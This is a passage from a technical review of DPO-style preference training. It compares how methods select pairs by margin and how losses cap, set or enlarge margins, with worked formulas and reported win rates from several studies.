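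Supervised training on the best responses alone reached 35.8%, close to DPO's 36.5%. This makes it more plausible that MixDPO's supervised stage can help. However, Pang and colleagues got only 0.27% from supervised training on ordinary UltraFeedback. Pan and colleagues drew their best responses from a larger pool, so those responses may have been better examples to imitate. The starting models and training settings also differed.

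High-quality responses do not help DPO if the preference label is arbitrary. Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same score. The length-controlled win rate was 2.68% when both responses were good and 2.88% when both were bad, compared with 3.73% for the starting model.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, studied pairs made from a model's own answers, where the usual practice is to choose the highest-scoring answer and reject the lowest. They sampled 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt, they calculated the mean reward μ and standard deviation σ, and picked answers at seven positions: the minimum, μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ, μ + 2σ and the maximum. They tested all 21 pairings of these positions on four models.

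Pairing a chosen answer at μ + 2σ with a rejected one at μ − 2σ worked best in most cases. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on these pairs reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than with maximum–minimum pairs. The maximum–minimum pairs had the largest external margins and the lowest training loss but produced a worse model, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

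Very small gaps gave much worse results. Keeping the chosen answer at μ + 2σ but moving the rejected one up to μ + σ reduced the win rate to 34.63%. The rejected answer mattered far more here than in Pan and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that the reward model can't reliably rank two answers from the same model that are only one standard deviation apart. Another is that a model gains less from imitating its own answers than from imitating a better model's, so it depends more on the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers. Beyond a moderate gap, both studies found little or no benefit from making the rejected answer worse.

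Xiao and colleagues turned this into a simple rule that pairs the best of n answers, as the chosen response, with the lowest-scoring of five, as the rejected one. Results mostly improved as n grew from 5 to 200, whereas they stalled or declined under the maximum–minimum rule. Xiao and colleagues treat the lowest of five as an approximation of μ − 2σ, but for normally distributed rewards it lies only about 1.16σ below the mean on average. The rejected answer's exact position may therefore matter less than avoiding the extreme.

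### Which differences could explain the disagreement

The five methods that select or sort existing pairs differ in almost every part of their setup:

| Method | Who computes the margin | Pairs favoured, and their sign | Length-normalised | β in training | Trained models | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeeS | A 3B model trained on 2,000 of the pairs, and a reward model | Highest combined score; strongly negative pairs ruled out | No | 0.01 in some runs | 3B–14B | GPT-4 models |
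| Selective DPO | Models trained on the other half of the data | Half with the lowest held-out loss, mostly positive | No | 0.01 | 3B–14B | AlpacaEval 2's judge and a reward model |
| Qi, Xu and Jin | A public model that has already had preference training | Lowest 10%, probably negative | No | Not reported | 8B for DPO | GPT-4o |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model itself after one pass over the pairs | Middle of the range, either sign | No | 0.1 | 410M–8B | GLM-4-Plus and Qwen3-32B |
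| Pang and colleagues | An AI judge's ratings | All pairs, never negative; near-ties get a supervised loss | Does not apply | 0.01 | 7B–8B | GPT-4.1 |

The source of the margin matters more to the disagreement than model size or length normalisation. *Less is More* found almost no correlation between implicit and external margins, so a pair that an AI judge rates as nearly tied may still have a large implicit margin. MixDPO's success with near-ties is therefore compatible with the evidence against pairs with negative implicit margins. Model size is an unlikely explanation, since the experiments for all five methods include models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Length normalisation can't explain the disagreement between the implicit-margin methods, because none of them used it in its main results.

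Qi, Xu and Jin's results conflict with those of *Less is More*, which also trained on the UltraFeedback pairs with the lowest implicit margins. In *Less is More*, training on the lowest 2,000 pairs gave far worse results than training on random pairs, whereas in Qi, Xu and Jin's experiment, training on the lowest 10% gave slightly better results.

The results may disagree because the selectors were trained differently. *Less is More* trained its selector on a sample of the dataset being filtered, so a very negative margin meant that a pair contradicted the dataset's general pattern. Qi, Xu and Jin's selector had acquired its preferences in earlier training, so a negative margin could come from a correct label that taught the new model something the selector had not learned.

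The results may also disagree because the studies kept different shares of the low end. The lowest 2,000 pairs are about 3% of UltraFeedback, and in the SHP experiment the lowest 5% did badly while the lowest 10% did well. The harmful pairs may be concentrated at the very bottom, with enough useful pairs just above them to offset the damage.

β and the length of training affect the comparison with full data, which even a random 10% of Skywork beat by 1.5 points in Qi, Xu and Jin's experiment. But they can't explain a difference between two subsets of the same size trained in the same way.

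Win rates are not comparable across papers. Before preference training, Tulu-3-8B had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% in Pan and colleagues' evaluation and 2.57% in Qi, Xu and Jin's. Rankings can change too. Gao and colleagues reported that Selective DPO clearly beat DPO on length-controlled win rate with Llama-3-8B, but in Pang and colleagues' evaluation it scored slightly below DPO. It still beat DPO on raw win rate, which suggests that longer answers contributed to the original gain.

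### An experiment that could decide it

The most useful experiment would train on every part of the ranking under the same conditions. A researcher could score each UltraFeedback pair twice, once with models trained on other parts of the dataset and once with a public model that has already had preference training. For each set of scores, the researcher would sort the pairs by signed margin and split them into ten groups of about 6,100. A fresh copy of the same 8B model would then train on each group, and on random groups of the same size, with the same β and number of steps. The same judge would evaluate all the trained models.

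If training on the lowest group gave better results than training on random pairs only with the public model's margins, the choice of selector would explain the conflict. If it gave worse results with both selectors, Qi, Xu and Jin's result would probably not hold under these conditions. Results that peaked in the middle groups would support Zhang and colleagues, and results that improved steadily towards the largest margins would support BeeS and Selective DPO. Splitting the lowest group further would show whether the harm is confined to the bottom few percent.

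With three seeds, the 20 margin groups would take about as much training as six passes over the full dataset, plus the compute needed to score the pairs. The groups would also need chosen responses of similar quality, which the researcher could arrange by matching the groups on an external score. Otherwise one group could produce better results simply because it contained better answers to imitate.

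## Experiments with losses that cap, set or enlarge the margin

Selection methods keep or drop pairs, whereas a change to the loss can adjust how strongly each pair updates the model and when those updates stop. Since 2024, researchers have proposed losses that restrain pairs with large margins, set a target margin for each pair based on the strength of the preference, or require larger margins from every pair. Most reportedly achieve higher win rates than plain DPO, even though some make opposite adjustments. These results show that plain DPO can be improved, but they are much weaker evidence for any particular interpretation of the margin.

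### One pair under five losses

Take a pair with a margin m of 3. The table shows the loss on this pair, and how strongly the loss pushes the margin up, for plain DPO and four alternatives:

| Loss | Formula | Loss at m = 3 | Upward push on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | −log σ(m) | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| Target of 2 | −log σ(m − 2) | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| Target of 4 | −log σ(m − 4) | 1.313 | 0.731 |
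| Capped at 2 | max(0, 2 − m)² | 0 | 0 |
| Squared, with a target of 2 | (m − 2)² | 1 | −2 |

A target inside the logistic function shifts the whole DPO curve to the right. With a target of 2, a pair at margin 3 gets the weight that plain DPO gives at margin 1, and the weight falls to 0.047 only at margin 5. The loss keeps raising the margin after it passes the target, so for a pair with a single label, the best margin is still infinite. The capped loss stops raising the margin at its target, while the squared loss, which has the same shape as IPO's, pulls the margin back down if it goes past the target.

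Training with a target also makes σ(m), the preference probability implied by a margin m, overstate how much people agree. If seven of ten annotators prefer A, plain DPO settles at a margin of 0.85, which corresponds to 70%. If every label carries a target of 1, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.43, which would correspond to 81%.

### Restraining well-separated pairs: β-DPO and MADPO

β-DPO, published in 2024, adjusts β for each batch:

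batch β = β × (1 + a × (H − H₀))

H is the batch's mean log-ratio difference, H₀ is a reference level, and a sets how strongly β responds. The method also samples pairs less often when their log-ratio differences are far from H₀.

Raising β weakens the loss's push on pairs that the model already separates well. The loss pushes on a pair's log-ratio difference h with strength β × σ(−βh). At h = 30 and β = 0.1, the margin is 3 and the push is 0.0047. Doubling β to 0.2 at the same h raises the margin to 6 and cuts the push to 0.0005. For a pair at h = 0, the same change doubles the push.

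The case for adapting β came from an experiment in which no single β suited both pairs with a small gap between the two responses and pairs with a large gap. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the results. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33% on small-gap pairs and raised it from 7% to 31% on large-gap pairs.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* objects that a batch can contain both kinds of pair, and that the rule can make β negative. With a = 0.5, this happens when the batch mean is more than 2 nats below H₀. A negative β would train the model to prefer the rejected responses. The paper's own method, MADPO, instead gives each pair a fixed weight based on its external margin e, taken from a reward model:

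loss = −w × log σ(m), where w = σ(c × e) / σ(e) if e > −τ, and w = 1 otherwise

The coefficient c is above 1 when the external margin e is smaller in size than the threshold τ, and below 1 when e is larger. This is meant to amplify pairs with small external margins and damp those with large ones. For a pair with many labels and a small external margin, the loss is lowest when the implicit margin m equals c × e. If c is 4, a pair with an external margin of 1 (73% agreement) would therefore get an implicit margin of 4 (98%).

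In the paper's experiment, Gemini 3 Flash compared summaries of 1,000 posts written by versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on TL;DR. It judged each pair in both orders, and only consistent verdicts counted as wins. Depending on the sampling temperature, MADPO's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO, 65 to 68 against IPO, and 2 to 11 against β-DPO.

Nearly all of this advantage came from the treatment of small external margins. A version without the damping beat the starting model by a net 80 to 83 points, compared with 42 to 45 for plain DPO and 48 to 52 for a version with only the damping. The full method was about level with the undamped version, except when the model always chose its most likely next token, in which case the full method had a net advantage of 5.2 points.

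The weights suggest a different explanation from the paper's. The external margin is negative when the reward model disagrees with the label. Suppose that c is 4 for small external margins and 0.2 for large ones, and that τ is 7:

| External margin of the chosen response | Weight |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.34 |
| −1 | 0.07 |
| −3 | below 0.001 |
| −10 | 1 |

Amplification raises a pair's weight by about a third when the reward model scores the chosen response higher, but a pair loses almost all its influence when the reward model scores the rejected response slightly higher. Damping never removes more than half the weight of a pair whose label matches the reward model's ranking, which may be why it mattered so little. Much of MADPO's success may therefore come from ignoring pairs whose labels contradict that ranking. Training plain DPO only on the pairs whose labels match it would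 test this.

Labels that conflict most strongly with the reward model get a weight of 1, because the formula would otherwise give them very large weights, such as about 2,600 at an external margin of −10 with c = 0.2. To test this cutoff, the paper reversed the labels of 30% of the training pairs, all with large external margins, and turned off gradient clipping. Gradients rose by orders of magnitude without the cutoff but stayed close to DPO's with it. The cutoff keeps training stable, but it also gives the most suspicious labels far more influence than mildly suspicious ones.

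AMaPO, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, belongs to the same family of losses, which restrain pairs that the model already separates well.

### ξ-DPO: a bound from the initial distribution

Every DPO margin is zero before training, so the initial distribution of margins offers no guide to a suitable cap. Fan and colleagues avoid this by dropping the reference model. Let a₊ be the average log-probability per token of the chosen response and a₋ that of the rejected one. Their gap is

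g = (a₊ − a₋) / |a₊ + a₋|

and it always lies between −1 and 1. With a₊ = −0.8 and a₋ = −1.2, for example, g is 0.2. The loss is

loss = L(ξ − g)²

L leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero. A pair therefore pushes towards the bound ξ and has almost no effect after passing it. Training treats the denominator of g as a constant.

To set ξ, Fan and colleagues compute g for every pair under the starting model and take a high quantile. They use the 95th percentile for data that a strong reward model has labelled, which they call low-gap, and the 99.9th percentile for data from a weaker one, which they call high-gap. The table gives the initial gaps and the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

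| Starting model and data | 5th percentile of g | 95th percentile of g | ξ | DPO | SimPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, weaker reward model | −0.28 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 40.2% | 43.8% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B, weaker reward model | −0.22 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 20.3% | 30.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, stronger reward model | −0.26 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 51.9% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, stronger reward model | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 70.4% | 72.4% | 75.4% |

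The median gap was 0.00 in all four datasets, so the starting models favoured the rejected response about as often as the chosen one. ξ-DPO beat both DPO and SimPO in every case.

A poorly chosen quantile could leave the model worse than before training. On the Llama data from the stronger reward model, moving from the 95th to the 99.9th percentile cut the length-controlled win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, below the starting model's 24.0%, and the model began to repeat itself. Setting the quantile too low did less harm. On the Mistral data, using the 95th percentile instead of the 99.9th lowered the win rate from 33.2% to 29.3%, which was still well above DPO's. Smaller changes had little effect. The win rate stayed between 56.4% and 57.5% from the 90th to the 95th percentile on the same Llama data, and between 32.4% and 33.2% from the 97th to the 99.9th on the Mistral data.

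The initial distribution of gaps is not enough to determine ξ, although Fan and colleagues present ξ as something a developer can read from it. The two Llama datasets have the same starting model and almost the same distribution, but their bounds are 0.90 and 0.35. The names "low-gap" and "high-gap" do not match the measurements either, since Mistral's "high-gap" data has a narrower spread than the "low-gap" Llama data. The choice between the two quantiles depends on the quality of the reward model that built the dataset, which is information about the labels that the distribution does not contain.

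Removing L, so that pairs beyond ξ were pulled back to it, cut the win rate on the second Llama dataset from 57.5% to 21.7%. Replacing L with a strict cutoff, which gives those pairs no gradient, left the win rate at 57.2%. Ignoring well-separated pairs was therefore harmless here, and the drop came from pulling them back. IPO also pulls pairs back to a target but reached 40.6% on the same data, so the harm probably also depends on the target and the scale of the gap.

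### Targets from the strength of a preference

DPO with an offset (ODPO), from 2024, gives stronger preferences larger targets:

loss = −log σ(m − t), where t grows with the difference between the two responses' scores

This has the opposite effect to damping. If a pair has a margin of 3 and a large score difference gives it a target of 4, ODPO's gradient for that pair is about 15 times as large as plain DPO's.

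Scores are not always available, and annotators who agree on which response is better may still give inconsistent ratings. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, therefore ask for a simpler judgment: given two preference pairs, which shows the clearer preference? Their loss uses the margin of the weaker pair as the target for the stronger one:

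loss = −log σ(m_strong − m_weak)

The weaker pair's margin serves only as a target and gets no gradient, since the model could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing its preference on that pair. The method computes the target with a slowly updated copy of the policy and limits it to between 0 and 10. If the stronger pair has a margin of 3 and the weaker one a margin of 2, the loss is the same as for a fixed target of 2.

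There are two ways to build the comparisons. Random sampling draws two pairs and asks which is stronger, so clear preferences appear more often as the pair being trained. Iterative sampling gives every pair the same number of weaker partners, so subtle preferences get equal attention. Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with six random seeds and used the dataset's scores to decide which pair was stronger. They also measured the correlation between implicit margins and score differences on test pairs:

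| Loss | Accuracy on test pairs | Correlation with score differences | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | 11.7% | – |
| Target of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 0.29 | 11.7% | 54.9% |
| Target equal to the score difference | 71.9% | 0.34 | 12.4% | 61.3% |
| Loss multiplied by the score difference | 72.1% | 0.34 | 11.0% | 53.7% |
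| Preferences over preferences, iterative | 80.0% | 0.24 | 12.3% | 57.8% |
| Preferences over preferences, random | 71.1% | 0.36 | 14.2% | 62.4% |

The judge in the last column was UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback. An independent reward model also ranked random sampling first and the score-difference target second.

Iterative sampling raised accuracy by almost 9 points but produced worse answers than random sampling. The gain came mostly from pairs with small score differences, and accuracy on the clearest pairs fell. Random sampling left accuracy unchanged and produced the best answers. Its margins also correlated most strongly with the scores, but a correlation of 0.36 leaves most of the variation in margins unexplained.

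To test whether the strength labels matter, Chittepu and colleagues flipped half of them at random, which removes all their information. Win rates fell under both sampling methods, as expected if the labels matter. The accuracy of the iterative version rose slightly, so this gain came from how the method samples pairs, not from the labels.

A second noise test is harder to reconcile with the first. The chance of a flip depended on how close the two preferences were in strength, and a temperature controlled the amount of noise. At a temperature of 16, two preferences whose score differences are 2 points apart keep the correct order only 53% of the time. Yet random sampling won 59% of its comparisons with DPO at that temperature, compared with 56% at a temperature of 1. Much of its advantage over DPO may therefore not require accurate strength labels.

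Another possible explanation is the loss itself. Its target is another pair's margin, which rises as training proceeds. If the two margins grow together, their difference stays near zero and the gradient weight stays near 0.5, whereas under plain DPO the weight shrinks. The model therefore keeps receiving larger updates for longer. Chittepu and colleagues matched the number of steps by giving the baselines a second pass, and none of them caught up with random sampling. This rules out the extra steps as the cause, but the comparison does not control for the size of the updates.

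The method also worked when GPT-4.1 labeled 5,000 randomly chosen pairs. Its win rate against DPO was 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for the score-difference target. On AlpacaEval 2, the two scored 11.1% and 10.4%, too close to show which was better.

### Dividing by a learned uncertainty

Two pairs can have equally strong labels even though one prompt is ambiguous and the other clear. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* adds a scale q for each prompt, which is meant to be larger where preferences are noisier. The scale can enter the loss in two places:

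advantage-only: loss = −log σ(m/q − t)

whole-residual: loss = −log σ((m − t)/q)

With a margin of 3, a target of 2 and a scale of 2, the expression inside σ is −0.5 in the advantage-only version and 0.5 in the whole-residual version. The advantage-only version raises the required margin to 4, so this pair's margin is still too small. The whole-residual version keeps the required margin at 2 and makes the loss less sensitive to deviations from it.

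Most prompts have only one pair, which cannot reveal a separate scale. The paper therefore learns q from held-out margins:

1. Divide the prompts into five parts and train five models, each without one of the parts.
2. Compute each pair's margin with the model that did not train on its prompt.
3. Fit a small network that predicts q from features of the prompt. It gives a smaller q where held-out margins exceed their targets and a larger one where they fall short.
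4. Freeze the network and train the final policy.

The network keeps q between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts. A third version of the loss also divides each implicit reward by the length of the response.

The experiments used HelpSteer3's human ratings of preference strength, from 1 to 3, as the targets. The length-normalised version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 65.3% of its comparisons with DPO on 800 prompts, according to a reward model. Setting q to 1 for every prompt reduced this to 56.6%. Compared directly, the learned scale beat the constant one 57.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.0%). On AlpacaEval 2's 805 instructions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the length-controlled win rates were 21.6% with the learned scale, 17.8% with the constant one and 16.4% for DPO.

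The scale helped, but there is little evidence that it measures uncertainty. An earlier version was meant to predict how much annotators disagreed. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with actual disagreement, yet the resulting policy won 56.0% of its comparisons with DPO on 400 prompts and 54.4% on 800. The paper rightly concludes that "policy utility is not evidence of noise recovery."

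Another early version learned the scale and the policy together, and nearly every scale rose to the maximum of 2. Most margins were still below their targets, and dividing a shortfall by a larger scale reduces the loss. A high q can therefore mean that the model's margins on a prompt are still below target, whether or not people disagree about that prompt. Response length can also distort the scale. The paper proves that, under simplified conditions, a prompt with more variable response lengths gets a larger scale even if its length-normalised margins match their targets exactly.

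Higher strength ratings go with more agreement among annotators. When all the other annotators of a pair preferred the same response, the remaining annotator also preferred it 96.4% of the time if the others had given weak ratings, and 100% of the time if they had given strong ones. But this doesn't show that a rating of 2 should mean twice the margin of a rating of 1.

### Larger targets for every pair: SimPO and γ-PO

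SimPO, also from 2024, uses average log-probabilities per token and gives every pair the same target γ:

loss = −log σ(β × (a₊ − a₋) − γ)

In the original SimPO experiments, raising the target margin γ kept improving how accurately the model ranked pairs, but the win rate rose and then fell. Larger target margins also made overoptimisation worse in Çağatan and Akgün's SimPO runs.

How large is too large depends on β. Dividing γ by β gives the target for the gap in average log-probability. Fan and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with three targets on each of two kinds of data:

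| Data | β | γ | γ/β | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-gap | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.2% |
| Low-gap | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 46.9% |
| Low-gap | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 49.5% |
| High-gap | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 31.5% |
| High-gap | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 30.7% |
| High-gap | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 30.2% |

They conclude that low-gap data is more sensitive to γ. But the runs also differed in β, so the experiment doesn't show how the high-gap data would respond to a target as extreme as the one that was disastrous on the low-gap data. That target, γ/β = 3, requires the average token of the chosen response to be about 20 times as probable as that of the rejected one. The most demanding target on the high-gap data, 0.6, requires it to be only 1.8 times as probable.

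A shared target also does not account for how much margins vary. If margins are normally distributed with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about a third of the pairs have margins below zero. A shared target puts the most pressure on the pairs furthest below it, including any with wrong labels.

γ-PO, from 2025, therefore redistributes the targets. It holds their average fixed, raises them for pairs with large margins and lowers them for pairs with small or negative ones. β-DPO and MADPO's damping do the reverse to well-separated pairs. RMO, another AAAI paper, likewise aims for larger or more varied margins.

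### Why opposite adjustments can both report gains

The methods appear to conflict partly because they use different margins. ODPO raises targets for pairs with large external score differences, while ξ-DPO ignores pairs that the current policy already separates. Since external and implicit margins barely agree, the two rules often affect different pairs, and both could be right. MADPO does conflict with ODPO, because it also acts on external margins but damps large ones. The damping contributed little to MADPO's results, though, so those results are weak evidence against ODPO.

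The losses also change how much the model trains overall. At the start of training, a target of 2 raises every pair's gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.88, and by a margin of 3 the weight is almost six times DPO's. A cap reduces training by ending it early for each pair that reaches the cap. A target will therefore look like an improvement if the DPO baseline has trained too little, and a cap will look like one if the baseline has trained too much. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, a second pass through the data reversed the order of two targets. The target of 1 improved from 54.9% to 57.6%, while the score-difference target fell from 61.3% to 56.1%.

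Unequal tuning makes the comparison with DPO even harder. Fan and colleagues list search ranges with three values of β for DPO but 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. Trying more settings raises the chance of finding a good one, regardless of the loss's assumptions about margins.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* offers a rare comparison under common conditions. It trained each method from the same starting models for 150 steps on HelpSteer3, and compared the answers with those of one DPO model per size. These are the win rates on 800 prompts, with ties counted as half:

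| Loss | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | 24.5% | 8.7% |
| Strength rating as target | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| ODPO, 0.75 × strength rating as target | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| γ-PO, applied to DPO | 54.6% | 49.8% |
| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Advantage-only scale | 56.9% | 53.3% |
| Whole-residual scale | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Whole-residual scale, length-normalised | 61.5% | 65.3% |

The rankings change with model size, and most of the differences are small. β-DPO, a strong method in the MADPO experiments, failed badly here. The 8B model trained with it gave answers more than twice as long as those of the DPO model. β-DPO's adaptation setting was the lowest of the three values the paper had tried, so an even lower one might have worked. With the chosen value, β falls to its floor of 0.001, a fiftieth of its normal level, whenever the batch's mean margin drops about 5 nats below its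 running average.

The paper tested γ-PO with a base target of 0.02 and a strong penalty on departures from it. With those settings, no pair's target can shift by more than about 0.00004, so the loss is practically plain DPO. Yet the 1B model trained with γ-PO won 54.6% of its comparisons with DPO, and the paper's 95% confidence interval, 51.3% to 57.9%, excludes 50%. Such intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for chance differences between training runs. If two nearly identical losses can produce a win rate more than 4 points above 50%, the results for both strength-based targets at 1B, and for ODPO at 8B, show no clear gain.

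The length-normalised method falls well outside that range at both sizes, but it also had five extra models to learn from, and the paper did not retune every baseline for the larger model. The method's advantage over the same loss with a constant scale is good evidence that some prompts benefit from a stronger push than others. Reassigning the learned scales to random prompts would show whether this advantage depends on which prompts get which scale or only on having scales that vary.

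The main evidence for using preference strength is Chittepu and colleagues' six-seed comparison, in which targets based on score differences beat a uniform target by about 6 points after one training pass. Those scores add information that ordinary labels lack. Losses that use only the policy's own margins don't have this information, and a low margin can come from a hard pair, a tie or a wrong label. Before trying one of these losses, a developer should tune plain DPO's β, learning rate and training length as carefully as they would tune the new loss.
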